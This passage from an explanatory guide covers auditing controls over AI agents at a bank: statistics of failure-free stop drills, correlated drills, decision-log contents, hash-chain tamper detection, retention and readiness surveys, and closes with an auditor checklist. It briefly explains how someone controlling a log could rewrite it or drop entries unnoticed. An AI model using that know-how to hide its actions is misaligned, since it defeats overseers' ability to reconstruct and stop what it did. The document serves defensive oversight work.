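Missed violations are the hardest to measure in live work. At the company whose agents perform 100,000 actions a day, 100 of those actions are violations and the gate misses five. If auditors checked 1,000 of the actions that the gate allowed, they would have only a 5% chance of finding any of the five. Planted violations solve that problem but include only what their writer thought of, so someone other than the rule's author should write them.

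### What a clean record proves

Suppose a control has passed n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no complications, for series of more than 30 patients. With fewer trials it overstates the limit a little:

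| Clean trials | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

300 stop drills without a failure support the claim that the switch fails less than 1% of the time. A year of monthly drills without a failure supports only a claim of less than 22%, and 300 monthly drills would take 25 years. The bank therefore needs automated drills on a copy of the system, plus a smaller number that involve people.

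The rule means that a switch with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass 300 drills in a row at most about 5% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the failure rate is under 1%.

Before the drills start, staff should decide what failure rate they can accept. If one of 300 drills fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.6%, and staff can't exclude the failure by calling it a practice run. Fixing the fault changes the system, so the count of drills starts again.

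### Why drills are seldom independent

The calculation assumes that each drill is an independent test of the switch. Real drills tend to use the same equipment, manager and script, often on a weekday morning. If the switch fails only when a queue is full at the end of the month, 300 drills run at other times will not reveal the fault. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the same warning about robot trials that share a setup or an operator.

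*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives a rough correction for repeated answers from a model. If any two trials have a correlation of ρ, then K trials are worth about

K ÷ (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Applied to 300 clean drills with a correlation of just 0.01, it leaves 75 and raises the upper limit from 1% to about 4%. With a correlation of 0.1, fewer than ten remain and the limit is about 27%. However many more drills the bank ran, they would never be worth more than ten.

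Nobody knows how correlated a particular bank's drills are, so this serves as a warning but can't be used to correct the result. Changing the conditions helps more than adding repetitions. The bank can vary the hour, the load, the person on duty, the type of fault and which copy of the gate loses its connection, and report the results for each condition separately.

### What the decision log should contain

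The log has to let an investigator reconstruct a decision months later. For one refund, it might hold:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and sequence number | 10:04:10, entry 48,211 |
| Request identifier, shared with the payment system | R-7730 |
| Agent, model and customer | Refund agent 12, model version, customer reference |
| Action and its inputs | Refund $640 on purchase P-881 to the paying account |
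| Facts the gate looked up | Price $640, earlier refunds $0, ten-minute total $17,150 |
| Rule and version | Refund rule, version 7 |
| Decision and mode | Allow, enforced |
| Approval | Clerk's reference, time and exact request approved |
| Result | Paid, according to the payment system |

The inputs to a gate's decision are the most important thing to log. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a draft internet standard for authorising agents requires a log to record the requested action but not inputs such as the recipient. A bank that kept only that minimum would know that its agent had requested a refund, but not how much or for whom. The gate's mode also matters, because an "allow" means something different when the gate isn't enforcing its rules.

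*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes also recording the instruction behind the action, what the tool returned and any chain of agents that passed on the authority. Links between one agent's output and another's input are the most expensive to store. The refund agent works alone, so its records can omit these links.

### Detecting changes and gaps

Someone who steals through the agent will want to alter the log. A hash chain makes this detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does, and each entry's fingerprint includes the one before it:

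```python
import hashlib

def fingerprint(previous, entry):
    return hashlib.sha256((previous + entry).encode()).hexdigest()

h1 = fingerprint("start", "1: refund $85, allow")
h2 = fingerprint(h1, "2: refund $640, hold")
h3 = fingerprint(h2, "3: refund $640, allow")
```

If someone changes $640 to $64 in entry 2, its fingerprint no longer matches h2. Replacing h2 with the new fingerprint makes h3 wrong, and so on to the end of the log.

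Someone who controls the whole log can rewrite it and recalculate every fingerprint. Kodathala notes that this is detectable only if someone else holds a copy of the latest fingerprint. The bank could send a copy to its auditor every hour. This would also reveal if anyone had removed entries made before the last copy.

The chain can't show that an entry is missing if the gate never wrote it. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes settings that discard selected kinds of decisions, or any decisions above a set number per second. A chain built from the remaining entries would pass every check, even if the missing ones came from the busiest minute of an incident. Finding them requires comparing the log with a record from another system, such as the list of payments.

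Zhao classifies a claim about an agent as contradicted, supported or undecidable. One example is the claim that a clerk approved every refund above $500 in March, under version 7 of the rule. If the approval records are complete, a single such refund without an approval contradicts the claim. Matching records for every such refund support it. If the bank has lost an hour of approvals and the other records show no violation, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record. Even perfect records can't show whether the clerk understood what she approved.

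### Retention and privacy

The bank should keep each entry for as long as someone can challenge the action, or longer where the law requires it. The EU limit for challenging an unauthorised payment is 13 months. The bank must also keep the old versions of its rules, so that reviewers can check an entry citing "refund rule, version 7" against that version. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), the EU AI Act doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering, but a hash chain adds so little overhead that the bank should use one anyway.

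Open Policy Agent can limit the personal data in the log by removing chosen fields from each entry before sending it out, and it marks which fields it removed. This suits passwords, which no investigator needs, but removing the amount or the purchase number would make the entry useless for replay.

*Mandato* (2026) stores hashes of sensitive values so the bank can later prove what a value was without keeping it in the log. A plain hash protects an account number poorly, because an outsider could hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this.

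People may also have a right to get their data erased, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody may alter. Kodathala's gateway encrypts personal data and, on request, clears it while leaving the log entry in place. The chain stays intact as long as its fingerprints don't depend on the cleared data. The hospital could do the same for patients' answers, after checking that medical-records law allows it.

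### How ready organisations are

Surveys suggest that few organisations test their controls for stopping AI. ISACA (2026) asked more than 3,400 professionals in auditing, security and related fields how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Of these, 56% didn't know, 32% thought it would take up to an hour and 7% thought it would take longer.

ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. The true share may be higher, since 39% didn't know whether such a process existed, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). ISACA sells AI training and credentials to the kind of people it surveyed.

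A more dramatic figure appears in the title of an American Banker article by Crosman (2026), in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. The underlying survey doesn't show that 72% of banks lack a kill switch. For Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), 230 US banking professionals answered this question in April: "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" They chose among four areas:

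- 37.83% chose reporting AI failures to regulators.
- 34.35% chose kill-switch protocols.
- The remaining 28% chose compensating customers or preparing for attacks.

The 72% is the sum of the first two figures. A banker whose employer has a kill switch could still consider it the weakest of the four areas, and one whose employer has none could have chosen reporting. The survey therefore can't show how many banks lack a switch, and it also counted people rather than banks. Wolters Kluwer (2026) nevertheless described the 34% of respondents in its press release as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". The company sells compliance products to banks and benefits if they feel unprepared.

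Kiteworks' *Your AI Agent Will Eventually Misbehave. Can You Stop It?* reports a late-2025 survey of 225 leaders on whether their organisations have the control. 60% lacked a kill switch, and 33% lacked audit trails good enough to use as evidence. Whether organisations have the control is closer to the right question, but Kiteworks sells such controls and the survey wasn't limited to banks.

Being confident in a control is a poor substitute for testing it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 68% of organisations were highly confident that they could see their AI agents, yet 82% had discovered unregistered ones in the past year, so at least half had done both. In Grant Thornton's *Banking insights* (2026), only 18% of bank executives were sure they could pass an independent audit of their AI controls. Grant Thornton is a consultancy with an interest in such audits.

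### A checklist for an auditor

In *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*, Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the FDIC, lists five things a bank should be able to produce on demand: an inventory of its AI systems, a trail for any decision, reports on changes in performance, a log of every override and stop, and attestations from suppliers. The list should also include drill results, because a bank could have all five and a kill switch that has never stopped anything. The auditor should choose which decisions to reconstruct and, where possible, watch a drill.

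| Question | Evidence to ask for | Sign of a control that exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI agents are running, and who owns them? | Register matched against credentials in use, including suppliers' products | Staff are "still cataloguing" |
| Can an agent act without passing the gate? | Failed attempts by other routes, and payment records matched with the log | A diagram, or a log that only the agent writes |
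| Is the gate enforcing its rules now? | Live settings, and a test request that the gate blocks | Rules marked "active" in an engine set only to log |
| Do the rules match the policy? | Each rule beside its source, with tests at the limits | The owner can't explain a limit |
| What happens when the gate fails? | Expected and actual results for each lost component | "It fails closed", with no dated test |
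| How long does a stop take? | Time of the last payment in a drill at peak load | The time when the screen showed "stopped" |
| Who can stop the agent at 3 a.m.? | Duty roster and an unannounced drill | One name, or a switch that needs a committee |
| What takes over? | Rehearsal with staff numbers and backlog | A plan that relies on people with other urgent work |
| Do reviewers catch errors? | Results with planted errors at normal workload | Near-total approval within seconds |
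| Is the log complete and unaltered? | Fingerprint held by an outsider, and a match with another system's records | A valid hash chain and nothing to compare it with |
| Do the tests cover today's system? | Versions of model, tools and rules in the test report and in use | A report older than the latest model |
| Can the supplier's part be stopped? | Contract terms and a joint drill | A model card or certificate |
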